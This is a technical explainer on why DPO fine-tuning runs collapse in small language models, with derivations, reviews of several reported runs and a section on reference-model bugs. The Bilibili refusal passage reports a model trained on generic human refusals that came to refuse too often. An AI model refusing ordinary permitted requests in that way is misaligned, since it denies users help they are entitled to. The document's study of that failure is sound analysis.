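# Why DPO runs collapse in small language models, and whether a behavioural constraint needs chosen/rejected pairs

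## What DPO optimises and what counts as a collapse

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes how a language model responds by training it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and instead minimises a loss function over a fixed file of comparisons. This takes little enough compute that people with modest hardware can try it on small models (up to about 8 billion parameters).

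In a typical attempt, someone wants a small model to follow one rule across prompts (a behavioural constraint), such as refusing a class of requests or keeping to a format. They collect a few hundred good answers, pair each with a bad one, and start DPO. Within the first steps, the model starts producing nonsense or the loss becomes NaN. The obvious alternative is to discard the bad answers and train directly on the good ones, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

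*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for that alternative from an attempt to stop code-completion models of 3 and 7 billion parameters from inventing methods and imports that do not exist. Each of the 100,000 training rows held the developer's real line of code and a plausible wrong line from a frontier model. SFT on the real lines alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score by 18.8 points on Delulu, the group's own benchmark of such inventions. How DPO uses the bad answers determines whether dropping them does any harm, and whether dropping them fixes a collapsed run depends on the kind of collapse.

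### The parts of a run

SFT trains a model to raise the probability of given target responses, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with parameters $\theta$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

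$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This loss does not include bad responses. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the target's probability must lower the probability of other responses, but the loss does not determine which ones.

DPO trains on preference pairs, each of which has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). It also needs a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ against which it measures change, usually a copy of the checkpoint from which training starts. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, gives this as the default.

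Many small-model runs also use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, to save memory. The method, described in *LoRA* (2021), freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and adds a trainable product $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$ and the rank $r$ is small. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, rank 16 reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to about 131,000. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the policy (the model in training) is initially identical to the frozen model, which helps when interpreting the first line of a training log.

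### The loss and its gradient

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to find the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model.

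This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ so that everything adds to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

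where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. Fitting the policy to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

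$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\Big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is how far a response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The margin $m_\theta$ is beta times the difference between the chosen response's change and the rejected one's. The loss depends on the policy only through this margin, so it does not change if both log-probabilities rise by 5 or both fall by 5.

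The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The same weight, $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, scales both pushes. It is close to 1 when the pair is badly out of order, one half at a margin of zero, and close to 0 once the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues regard this shrinking weight as important. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which also raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one but lacks this weight. On a summarisation task, unlikelihood training produced samples that mostly repeated the word "when".

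Beta appears twice in the gradient, once in front and once inside the margin, which probably explains why descriptions of it seem to conflict. Hugging Face describes it as the strength of the preference signal, while *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the strength of the KL penalty. Both are right about part of the run, because a higher beta makes the gradient larger at the start, but the weight then fades after a smaller change in the model. To reach a margin of 2 at a beta of 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the chosen response must gain 20 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, which multiplies the odds between the two by about 485 million. The required gain is 4 at a beta of 0.5, their setting for summarisation, and 40 at 0.05, so lower values let the model drift further.

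### One pair worked by hand

Suppose the rule is that a model should refer questions about drug doses to a pharmacist. The chosen response does so, and the rejected response names a dose. The starting model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −35. Beta is 0.1.

| State of the policy | log-prob. chosen | log-prob. rejected | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Margin | Loss |
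|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step zero | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −39 | −37 | +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both down | −43 | −41 | −3 | −6 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Chosen down, rejected unchanged | −41 | −35 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

At step zero the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities, so both changes and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log(1/2) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The starting values of −40 and −35 don't affect this. Every pair in any dataset starts at 0.693 if the reference is the starting checkpoint and the two models compute their probabilities in the same way. Some coding faults change this starting loss, so checking it can detect them.

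The next row shows the outcome most people picture. The chosen response rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 2, which gives a gap of 3, a margin of 0.3 and a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-0.3}) = 0.554$. The row after it has the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response has become about twenty times less likely than it was.

A real log looks much like the top of this table. In Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, a sample run about 8 per cent of the way through has a loss of 0.684, with average rewards (beta times the log-probability change) of 0.054 for chosen responses and 0.032 for rejected ones. A single pair with that reward gap of 0.021 would have a loss of 0.682. The logged loss is slightly higher because the loss curve is convex, so averaging over pairs with different reward gaps can only raise it.

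Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, print the loss without the reference model, using only the policy's log-probabilities. Code written from that version would give the pharmacist pair a starting loss of 0.974, and the 0.693 check would no longer apply.

### Five outcomes that go by one name

Strictly, a collapse is a run that ends in numerical failure, broken text or loss of general ability. People also use the word for likelihood displacement and for good metrics with no change in behaviour. Each of these five outcomes needs different evidence. The names in code type below are the ones Hugging Face's trainer writes to its log.

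Numerical failure is the easiest kind of collapse to recognise. `loss` or `grad_norm` (the size of the gradient before clipping) becomes infinite or "not a number", and once such values reach the weights, the model cannot produce usable text. A very large but finite loss is a bad sign, but it is not numerical failure. When the margin is strongly negative, the loss is roughly the margin's absolute value, so a margin of −50 gives a loss of about 50.

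A model can produce repetitive or broken text even when all its numbers are finite. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a clear case, though in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is far above the small range. In one DPO run at a beta of 0.05, the model ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the team raised beta to 0.2 for that run.

The damage can also be partial, with a model learning the intended behaviour but writing worse prose. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters not to go along with a child's mistakes in autism therapy dialogues. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised the share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged acceptable from 58 to 87 per cent. They also found that DPO shifted the probability of the end-of-text token, and that this shift was associated with overlong and repetitive output.

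The log contains only indirect signs of this. `entropy`, the spread of the model's next-token predictions, may fall or rise sharply, but the trainer computes it on the responses in the dataset, while repetition occurs in text the model generates. The reliable check is to sample responses during training and measure them. Lai and colleagues counted repeated four-token sequences, and the share of samples that reach the length limit is also easy to compute.

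Likelihood displacement occurs when the chosen response's probability falls while the margin grows, as in the "both down" row of the table. `rewards/margins` rises and `loss` falls, so both look healthy. Displacement shows up in a falling `logps/chosen` or in `rewards/chosen`, which would be +0.1 when the chosen response gains and −0.3 when both responses fall. It is common enough that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it as one of DPO's core issues. A model can lose probability on one particular wording and still write good answers, depending on where the lost probability goes.

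Metrics computed on the training pairs cannot reveal over-generalised behaviour, because the failure occurs on prompts outside the dataset. If every chosen response in the pharmacist dataset is a referral, a model that refers all questions to a pharmacist, including those about train times, can have an excellent loss, margin and accuracy. A second evaluation set of ordinary questions can detect the problem, with a normal answer as the chosen response and a referral as the rejected one. `rewards/accuracies` on that set should drop if referrals have become more likely on all prompts. Counting referrals in sampled answers is a more direct test.

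In the remaining case, a run has perfect metrics but the model behaves as it did before training. `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, and reward measures change from the reference model. The pair in the second row of the table counts as correct, even though the rejected response is still about seven times more likely than the chosen one, down from 148 times before training. Comparing `logps/chosen` with `logps/rejected` reveals this, with some allowance for differences in length. But that comparison covers only the two responses in each pair, and the model may usually write something that resembles neither.

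Metrics can also improve while the generated text gets worse. The forum thread *DPOConfig* relays practitioners' complaints of "better margins, worse generations" when pairs are too similar or the dataset is small. These complaints are second-hand and give little indication of how often this happens. *Antislop* (2025) reports a measured case in which DPO could train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to only 40 per cent accuracy on the preference pairs before the output degraded substantially. In that case, checking the accuracy would have given some warning.

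### Three questions inside "is contrast necessary?"

Explicit contrast is a training signal that identifies a particular response to make less likely. DPO has it and SFT does not, but comparisons of the two often change other things as well. People still tend to treat them as tests of contrast. It helps to ask separately whether a constraint needs rejected responses at all, whether they must share a prompt with a chosen response, and whether they must come from the model being trained.

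The original DPO experiments include a fair test of whether training needs rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues further trained one 6-billion-parameter summarisation model on the same preference data, using either DPO or SFT on the chosen summaries only. DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61 per cent of the time, while SFT did not significantly improve on the starting model. But the chosen summaries came from a similar model, so there was little to learn from imitating them. In the code-completion work, the chosen lines came from human developers, and SFT improved the model a great deal. The value of rejected responses seems to depend on how much the chosen ones differ from what the model would already write.

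Lai and colleagues argue that positive examples alone are often insufficient, and their SFT models perform much worse than their DPO models. But their SFT data were general therapy dialogues, while DPO started from the resulting model and added 912 pairs that targeted the fault being tested. The gap could come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses or from the more relevant data.

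In DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If the good and bad answers came from different prompts, their normalising terms would differ and would not cancel. A method without pairs therefore needs another baseline for what counts as a high or low reward. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), for example, learns from responses individually labelled good or bad. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to programs that pass or fail their tests, where a result is usable even without an opposite result to pair it with. Because a method can learn from both good and bad responses without pairing them, evidence that rejected responses help does not by itself show that pairs help.

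Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, which is a property of the data and does not depend on the loss. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference model, so they are on-policy when training starts. They advise first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference if the only available pairs came from another source, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and that source. On-policy sampling matters particularly for rejected responses, because lowering the probability of a sentence the model would never have produced changes its behaviour little, unless the effect spreads to sentences it does produce.

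Practitioners have not settled whether the responses need to be on-policy. Lambert reports that work around Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, supported including some on-policy responses in the data. According to the later idea of "delta learning", the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than their source. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on pairs of this kind, with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mixed pairs are also common. For example, Feng and Yang paired Shakespeare's own continuation of a sonnet with one written by their small model, so only the rejected response was on-policy.

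## Reports of small-model runs that collapsed or held

The runs in this section come from students, one practitioner and a company describing its own release. Even a single run can rule out some causes. For example, if the same script works on one dataset and fails on another, the failure probably doesn't come from a fault that would break every run. Several of these reports use the word "collapse", but they describe different outcomes.

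### More pairs from the same prompts

Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to write the last eleven lines of a Shakespeare sonnet given the first three. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO started from an SFT model and ran for up to eight epochs (passes through the data) in batches of eight, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.2.

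Feng and Yang tried DPO on several sets of pairs, including 97 pairs from the sonnets they had already used for SFT and 65 from sonnets they had held back. To get more data, they kept five rejected continuations for each of those 65 prompts, which gave 325 pairs. DPO raised the score by 0.19 points with the 97 pairs and by 0.28 with the 65. With the 325 pairs, no checkpoint beat the SFT model, and they write that this run "collapses".

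This may not have been a collapse in the strict sense. Feng and Yang give no examples of broken text from the run, no loss curve, and no figure for how far the score fell. The gains in the other two runs are tiny. When they sampled from one SFT checkpoint with 20 random seeds, the scores ranged from 41.20 to 42.42, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the reported gains come from single evaluations, they are about the size of the sampling noise. Averages over 20 seeds would be more convincing, but those seeds vary only the sampling, and each dataset still has only one training run.

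Feng and Yang blame the narrow set of prompts, which the model saw repeatedly with slightly different rejected continuations. That is plausible, but the larger dataset also meant about 41 updates per epoch instead of 9. The number of updates probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the 65-pair run reached its best score after roughly 40 updates, about as many as the 325-pair run made in its first epoch. The rejected responses also changed. In the smaller sets, each rejected response was the continuation least like Shakespeare's among those that passed the filter. The larger set kept five per prompt, which brought in continuations closer to the original, so the chosen and rejected responses share more wording.

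The two smaller runs make it unlikely that a fault ruins all training, but a fault could still do partial harm. For example, the code may lack a reference model. Feng and Yang's printed loss omits it, and they don't describe one anywhere in their method. But a printed formula is weak evidence about the code. Pant (2025) prints a loss with the same omission in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, but trained with TRL, the Hugging Face library whose DPO trainer supplies a reference model by default.

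If the sonnet code really had no reference model, the effect could be large. Eleven lines of verse come to about 110 tokens. Suppose GPT-2 assigns Shakespeare's lines a log-probability 0.5 lower per token than its own. The total gap at the start is then 55. With a beta of 0.2, this gives a margin of −11 and a gradient weight of almost 1, compared with one half at the start of a normal run. Training would weight every such pair at nearly full strength until GPT-2 assigned Shakespeare's version about the same probability as its own.

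The same model did well on another task, deciding whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same thing. Here Feng and Yang had 283,011 training examples, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. DPO alone reached 89.46 per cent accuracy, SFT alone reached 89.87, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05, with one run each. This looks like evidence that DPO can work without SFT first. But with only two possible labels, the two methods are almost the same. Let $z$ be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The probability of the correct label is then $\sigma(z)$, and the losses are

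$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's value of $z$, or zero if the code has no reference model. Both losses fall as $z$ rises, and a rise in $z$ always makes the correct label more likely. Likelihood displacement is therefore impossible on this task, because any probability the wrong label loses must go to the correct one. In free text it can go to some third response. Feng and Yang themselves attribute the good DPO-only result to how closely the preference signal resembles the supervised one.

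### A looping model and its repair

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human labels with feedback from an AI that follows a short list of written principles. Anthropic's model had about 52 billion parameters. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried the method on Llama 3 8B, using DPO instead of the original reinforcement learning.

After basic instruction training, the model answered harmful questions, criticised its answers against one of the principles and rewrote them. Zhang ran SFT on 10,000 of these rewritten answers. The resulting model then answered each harmful question twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer, which gave 5,000 training pairs. Both responses in each pair were on-policy when DPO began.

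Attack prompts succeeded against the final model 42 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent for the instruction-tuned baseline. The model also lost some general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. Its text also collapsed into repetition, with closing pleasantries such as "Have a great day! :)" repeated over and over at the end of its answers.

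Zhang blames the SFT data, because many of the rewritten answers contained strings of repeated emojis, which the model may have learned to imitate. If so, the model should already have been looping before DPO. But Zhang gives results only for the instruction-tuned baseline and the final model, not for the model after SFT, so either stage could have caused the loop. DPO is a plausible cause because Lai and colleagues found that it shifted the probability of the end-of-text token. A model that rarely produces that token keeps generating text, and more goodbyes are a likely continuation of a goodbye. The DPO settings can't be ruled out either, since Zhang doesn't report the learning rate, beta or number of epochs.

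In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later Stanford course project, Zhang tried the proposed repair of having a stronger model clean the data. GPT-4o-mini removed loops, emojis, stray foreign characters and cut-off sentences, with instructions to keep every refusal as firm as before. Zhang applied this cleaning to the rewritten answers before SFT and to both responses in each pair before DPO. Over the 39 steps of DPO, the logged loss fell from 0.684 to 0.601 and the average margin rose from 0.020 to 0.377. The chosen responses became more likely, and entropy fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. Zhang concludes that the run was stable and free of collapse.

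All of this evidence comes from the training log, but the original problem was in the generated text. Zhang wrote code to measure repetition, helpfulness and attack success, but reports no results from it. Zhang also notes that the new curves match "the healthy portion" of the original run's curves, so a run can evidently have curves like these for a while and still produce a looping model.

Tied rewards can make preference accuracy look too low at the start of a run. Every reward is zero before the first update, so a strict comparison counts every pair as wrong. Zhang takes the logged accuracy of 0.316 at step 10 to mean that the model started below chance, but an average over the first ten steps would include some of these ties.

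The two studies also differed in more than cleaning. The follow-up used 9,844 training pairs, almost twice as many as before. It ran for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a beta of 0.1, but without the original settings we can't tell whether this was gentler. The reference model may also have been different. Zhang describes the reference model in the original study as typically a "periodically updated copy" of the policy, while the follow-up used the SFT model and computed its log-probabilities once in advance, so it was certainly frozen. If the original run did update its reference, each update would have reset the margins to zero and let the model drift further. This could have contributed to the collapse even without any emojis, though the phrase may just be a loose description of DPO. Training on the uncleaned data with the follow-up's settings would separate the effect of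 cleaning from the other changes.

Outsiders may not be able to finish the evaluation with the released DPO model. Hugging Face lists it at 266 thousand parameters and the SFT model at 8 billion. Llama 3 8B has 65 normalisation vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 266,240 numbers in total, so the upload probably contains only those vectors and none of the large weight matrices.

### Perfect accuracy and missing rows

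A run can also fit its pairs perfectly without changing the behaviour. *When SFT and DPO could not teach "don't drop the row"* (Shen, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to clean up spreadsheets without losing real data. Shen built 80 pairs in which the chosen table kept every row and the rejected table was missing a random fraction of them. The loss had fallen to 0.001 by iteration 30, training accuracy reached 1.0 and the final margin was 7.7. On a stress test with tables of 15 to 25 rows, the preservation score was 0.20, below the 0.85 Shen required. The best SFT runs had scored 0.25.

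The small drop from 0.25 to 0.20 means little, because Shen doesn't give the number of test tables. It matters more that the score stayed so far below the target. The training log rules out numerical failure and shows that DPO did fit the pairs. The settings may still have been poor, since Shen doesn't give the model size, learning rate or beta. The model may also have memorised the 80 examples.

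Shen's more ambitious explanation is that SFT and DPO train on finished outputs, while rows are kept or dropped during generation. On this view, a preserved row is only the absence of a deletion, which SFT cannot teach. This doesn't fit the SFT loss, which applies to each token in turn. When the target table continues after row 12, training raises the probability of the token that starts row 13 and lowers the probability of the alternatives, including the end-of-text token. SFT therefore directly trains the model to continue at the end of every row. The gap between training and generation is narrower than Shen suggests. In training, the model always continues from a correct partial table, while in use it has to continue from its own mistakes.

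The rejected tables suggest a simpler explanation for the DPO run. Shen suggests that the model becomes more likely to stop as the table gets long, which would cut rows from the end, but the rejected tables were missing rows at random. If Shen is right, DPO was mostly training the model against errors it rarely made. The training signal also faded quickly, because at a loss of 0.001 the weight on each pair's gradient is only about 0.001. By iteration 30 the model had learned some difference between the chosen and rejected tables, and gradients that small would do little to teach it another.

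The next step would have been reinforcement learning with the grader's score as the reward, but Shen chose not to run it, so there is no evidence that it would have worked. SFT was not a safe alternative here either, since one of the four SFT runs suffered what Shen calls mode collapse, without giving further detail. This is one practitioner's account, on a site whose footer describes its contents as "half-baked ideas". It is a useful example of good metrics alongside bad behaviour, but weak evidence for a general claim about what DPO can teach.

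### Refusals by people and refusals by the model

Bilibili, a Chinese video company, had more success with DPO on a 1.9-billion-parameter model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used over 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. They started from an SFT model and trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.1.

The safety pairs are the closest match here to installing a behavioural constraint. For the chosen responses, Li and colleagues compared a collection of human-written refusals with refusals from the SFT model itself, which they induced by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had before. Training on the model's own refusals taught it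 to turn down unsafe requests without these side effects, so Li and colleagues adopted them.

They attribute the difference to perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The human refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, so the model was unlikely to generate them, and training had to change it a lot to make them likely. This supports using on-policy data for the chosen responses, whereas the earlier argument for on-policy sampling mainly concerned the rejected ones.

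The one example that Li and colleagues print suggests another explanation. The prompt asks how to make a computer virus. The human-written response apologises, says it cannot answer for now and invites another question. It never mentions viruses and would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal explains what a virus does and why spreading one is illegal, then gives advice on protecting a computer. Raising the probability of a generic apology can easily make it more likely on every prompt, much like the pharmacist model that referred questions about train times. A refusal that discusses viruses in detail is less likely to appear in an answer about cooking. The comparison therefore changed how specific the refusals were as well as who wrote them. To separate the two, someone could have the SFT model produce short generic refusals and have people write specific ones.

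Li and colleagues give no refusal rates or forgetting scores for either version, so the size of the problem is unknown. They do report overall results for the final model on an in-house test of more than 300 prompts, marked out of 3, where DPO raised the average from 2.295 to 2.318. Writing improved by 0.124, while knowledge fell by 0.095, which they describe as essentially no change. That drop is larger than the gain in any category except writing, but without repeated runs it is hard to know if either is real.

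### DPO with and without SFT first

Pant trained Meta's OPT-350M on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences with about 160,000 training examples. SFT ran for two epochs on only the chosen responses, and DPO ran for one epoch on the chosen/rejected pairs, using LoRA. A separate reward model scored the answers to 50 harmful prompts and 50 ordinary ones, and Pant counted answers above a hand-picked threshold as harmless or helpful.

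| Model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

DPO more than doubled this very small model's rate of helpful answers, so it clearly did not wreck the model. SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness than SFT followed by DPO, although Pant claims the combination was best on every metric. The harmlessness results are too close to rank the four models, because the six-point gap between DPO and the base model is three answers out of 50, and all four had nearly identical average reward scores on these prompts.

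The comparison between SFT and DPO isn't a fair test of whether rejected responses help, because the DPO model was trained for half as many epochs and only through LoRA. Pant also found many pairs in which the chosen response seemed no less harmful than the rejected one, which hurts DPO because it learns from the difference between them. The test capped answers at 50 tokens, so it could miss a model that looped at the end of its answers, as Zhang's did.

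The helpfulness scores do give some support to running SFT before DPO, as does *Role of SFT in RL Tuning of Qwen2.5*, a student project on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With SFT first, the project's DPO loss was about 75 per cent lower after a similar number of steps, its gradient norm was about 60 per cent lower, and both were steadier. But a lower DPO loss only means a wider margin, and Shen's run had an excellent margin.

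### Few seeds, missing settings and selective reporting

A comparison of the settings shows how little these runs can establish about causes.

| Run | Parameters | Training pairs | Learning rate | Beta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Yang, sonnets | 124 million | 325, from 65 prompts | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | No gain over SFT |
| Feng and Yang, paraphrases | 124 million | 283,011 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | Held |
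| Zhang, original study | 8 billion | 5,000 | Not given | Not given | Looping text |
| Zhang, follow-up | 8 billion | 9,844 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | Healthy log, no text results |
| Shen | Not given | 80 | Not given | Not given | Perfect metrics, rule not kept |
| Li and colleagues, final model | 1.9 billion | Over 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | Held |
| Pant | 350 million | About 160,000 | Not given | Not given | Held, less helpful than SFT |

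The reports of the two clearest failures, Zhang's looping model and Shen's spreadsheet model, both omit the learning rate and beta. Those are the first settings to check, because a learning rate that is too high can ruin a run whatever the data. Successful runs can be just as poorly documented. The page for Hugging Face's *gpt2-dpo* lists a healthy-looking margin of 0.30 and an accuracy of 65 per cent, but it also lists the training dataset as "None" and has "More information needed" under training data.

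None of the reports in the table gives results for the same configuration trained with several seeds, so a single failure or success could be due to chance. This matters most for the small datasets, where running a few dozen updates in a different order might change the outcome.

Selective publication adds another bias. A company that releases a model describes the recipe that worked and gives the failed version a sentence or two without numbers, as Bilibili did with its human-written refusals. Someone working alone has more reason to post about a strange failure than about a run that went as expected. Counting reports therefore can't show how often DPO collapses in small models, or whether it collapses more often than SFT.

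Controlled studies are a better guide to that. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter) compared different splits of a fixed data budget between SFT and preference training, across four tasks and several model sizes. With fewer than 1,000 annotated examples, SFT alone did best. This agrees with the weak results that Feng and Yang and Shen got from their small sets of pairs, but a method can do worse than SFT without making the model collapse. DPO did collapse in Erfanian and colleagues' code-completion study, which is more direct evidence because it compared DPO with SFT on the same data.

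## Implementation faults and the checks that expose them

Blaming DPO or the data for a collapse requires evidence that the code computes the DPO loss correctly. A successful SFT run on the same data doesn't provide that evidence, because SFT doesn't use a reference model, rejected responses or beta, so it skips much of the code that could be wrong. If switching from DPO to SFT stops the collapse, the cause may therefore still have been a bug in the DPO code.

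A correct DPO run has properties that take only a few minutes to check, such as a starting loss of 0.693. Most of the documented cases below involve TRL or the Hugging Face libraries around it. TRL's behaviour has changed between versions, so an old script may now do something different.

### The wrong reference model

A missing reference model gives the pharmacist pair a starting loss of 0.974. The cause can be a setting as easily as a bug. Cerebras's DPO code has a `reference_free` switch that replaces the supplied reference model with one that gives every response the same probability.

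With LoRA, the reference model is easier to get wrong. A library can temporarily switch off the adapter (the trained low-rank matrices) and use the frozen weights as the reference. PyTorch documents *disable_adapter* for this use. This saves the memory of a second model, and alvarobartt pointed out that a popular notebook for training Mistral 7B therefore didn't need to load one. Another user passed a separate reference model to TRL and got a runtime error, which is easy to diagnose because it stops the run. Removing the separate model fixed the problem.

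A less obvious fault can occur when the SFT stage also used LoRA. If DPO continues training the SFT adapter, disabling that adapter to get the reference model gives the base model from before SFT. Suppose SFT had raised the pharmacist pair's chosen response from −60 to −40 and its rejected response from −45 to −35. Relative to the base model, these are changes of +20 and +10, so DPO starts with a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, as if the model had already learned some of the preference. The gradient weight is 0.27 instead of one half, and the loss measures drift from the base model instead of the SFT model. This seems more likely to weaken training than to produce broken text.

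For version 0.7.10 of TRL, Hugging Face listed three ways to handle an SFT adapter:

- Load two copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter. This works but uses a lot of memory.
- Merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then returns the SFT model.
- Load the SFT adapter twice under different names, training one copy and keeping the other as the reference.

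If SFT used a base model compressed to 4 bits, merging the adapter into the uncompressed weights lowers performance by 1 to 2 per cent. It also apparently produces more empty responses, which someone could mistake for damage from DPO.

Hugging Face's current documentation shows how to continue training an existing adapter with the default reference, which is the starting policy. AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes another library, where the reference is a frozen copy of the starting adapter by default, or the model with the adapter switched off as an option. The same training plan can therefore produce different reference models in different software, and checking the starting loss is a quick way to find out which one a run has.

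Two other reference faults leave the starting loss at 0.693. In the first, the script loads the base model without the SFT adapter, so the policy and reference match but are both the wrong model. Sampling a few answers before training should reveal this, because they won't resemble the SFT model's.

In the second, custom code sets `ref_model = model` without making a copy. Both names then refer to the same weights, so the margin stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.693. The policy still receives gradients if the code correctly treats the reference log-probabilities as constants. The weight on these gradients stays at one half, so nothing reduces the push against the rejected responses. This could plausibly wreck a model without changing the loss.

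### Dropout and number formats

Dropout randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values during training. If it is active in the policy but not in the reference, the two models give different log-probabilities even when their weights are identical. Suppose this adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probability changes. At a beta of 0.1, the margin then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average starting loss rises to about 0.72. TRL avoids this by disabling dropout in both models by default.

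LoRA can have its own dropout, which doesn't affect the starting loss because the adapter's output is zero at the start whatever dropout does to its input. After some training, running the same batch twice with no update in between will reveal it, because without dropout the log-probabilities should match apart from tiny rounding differences.

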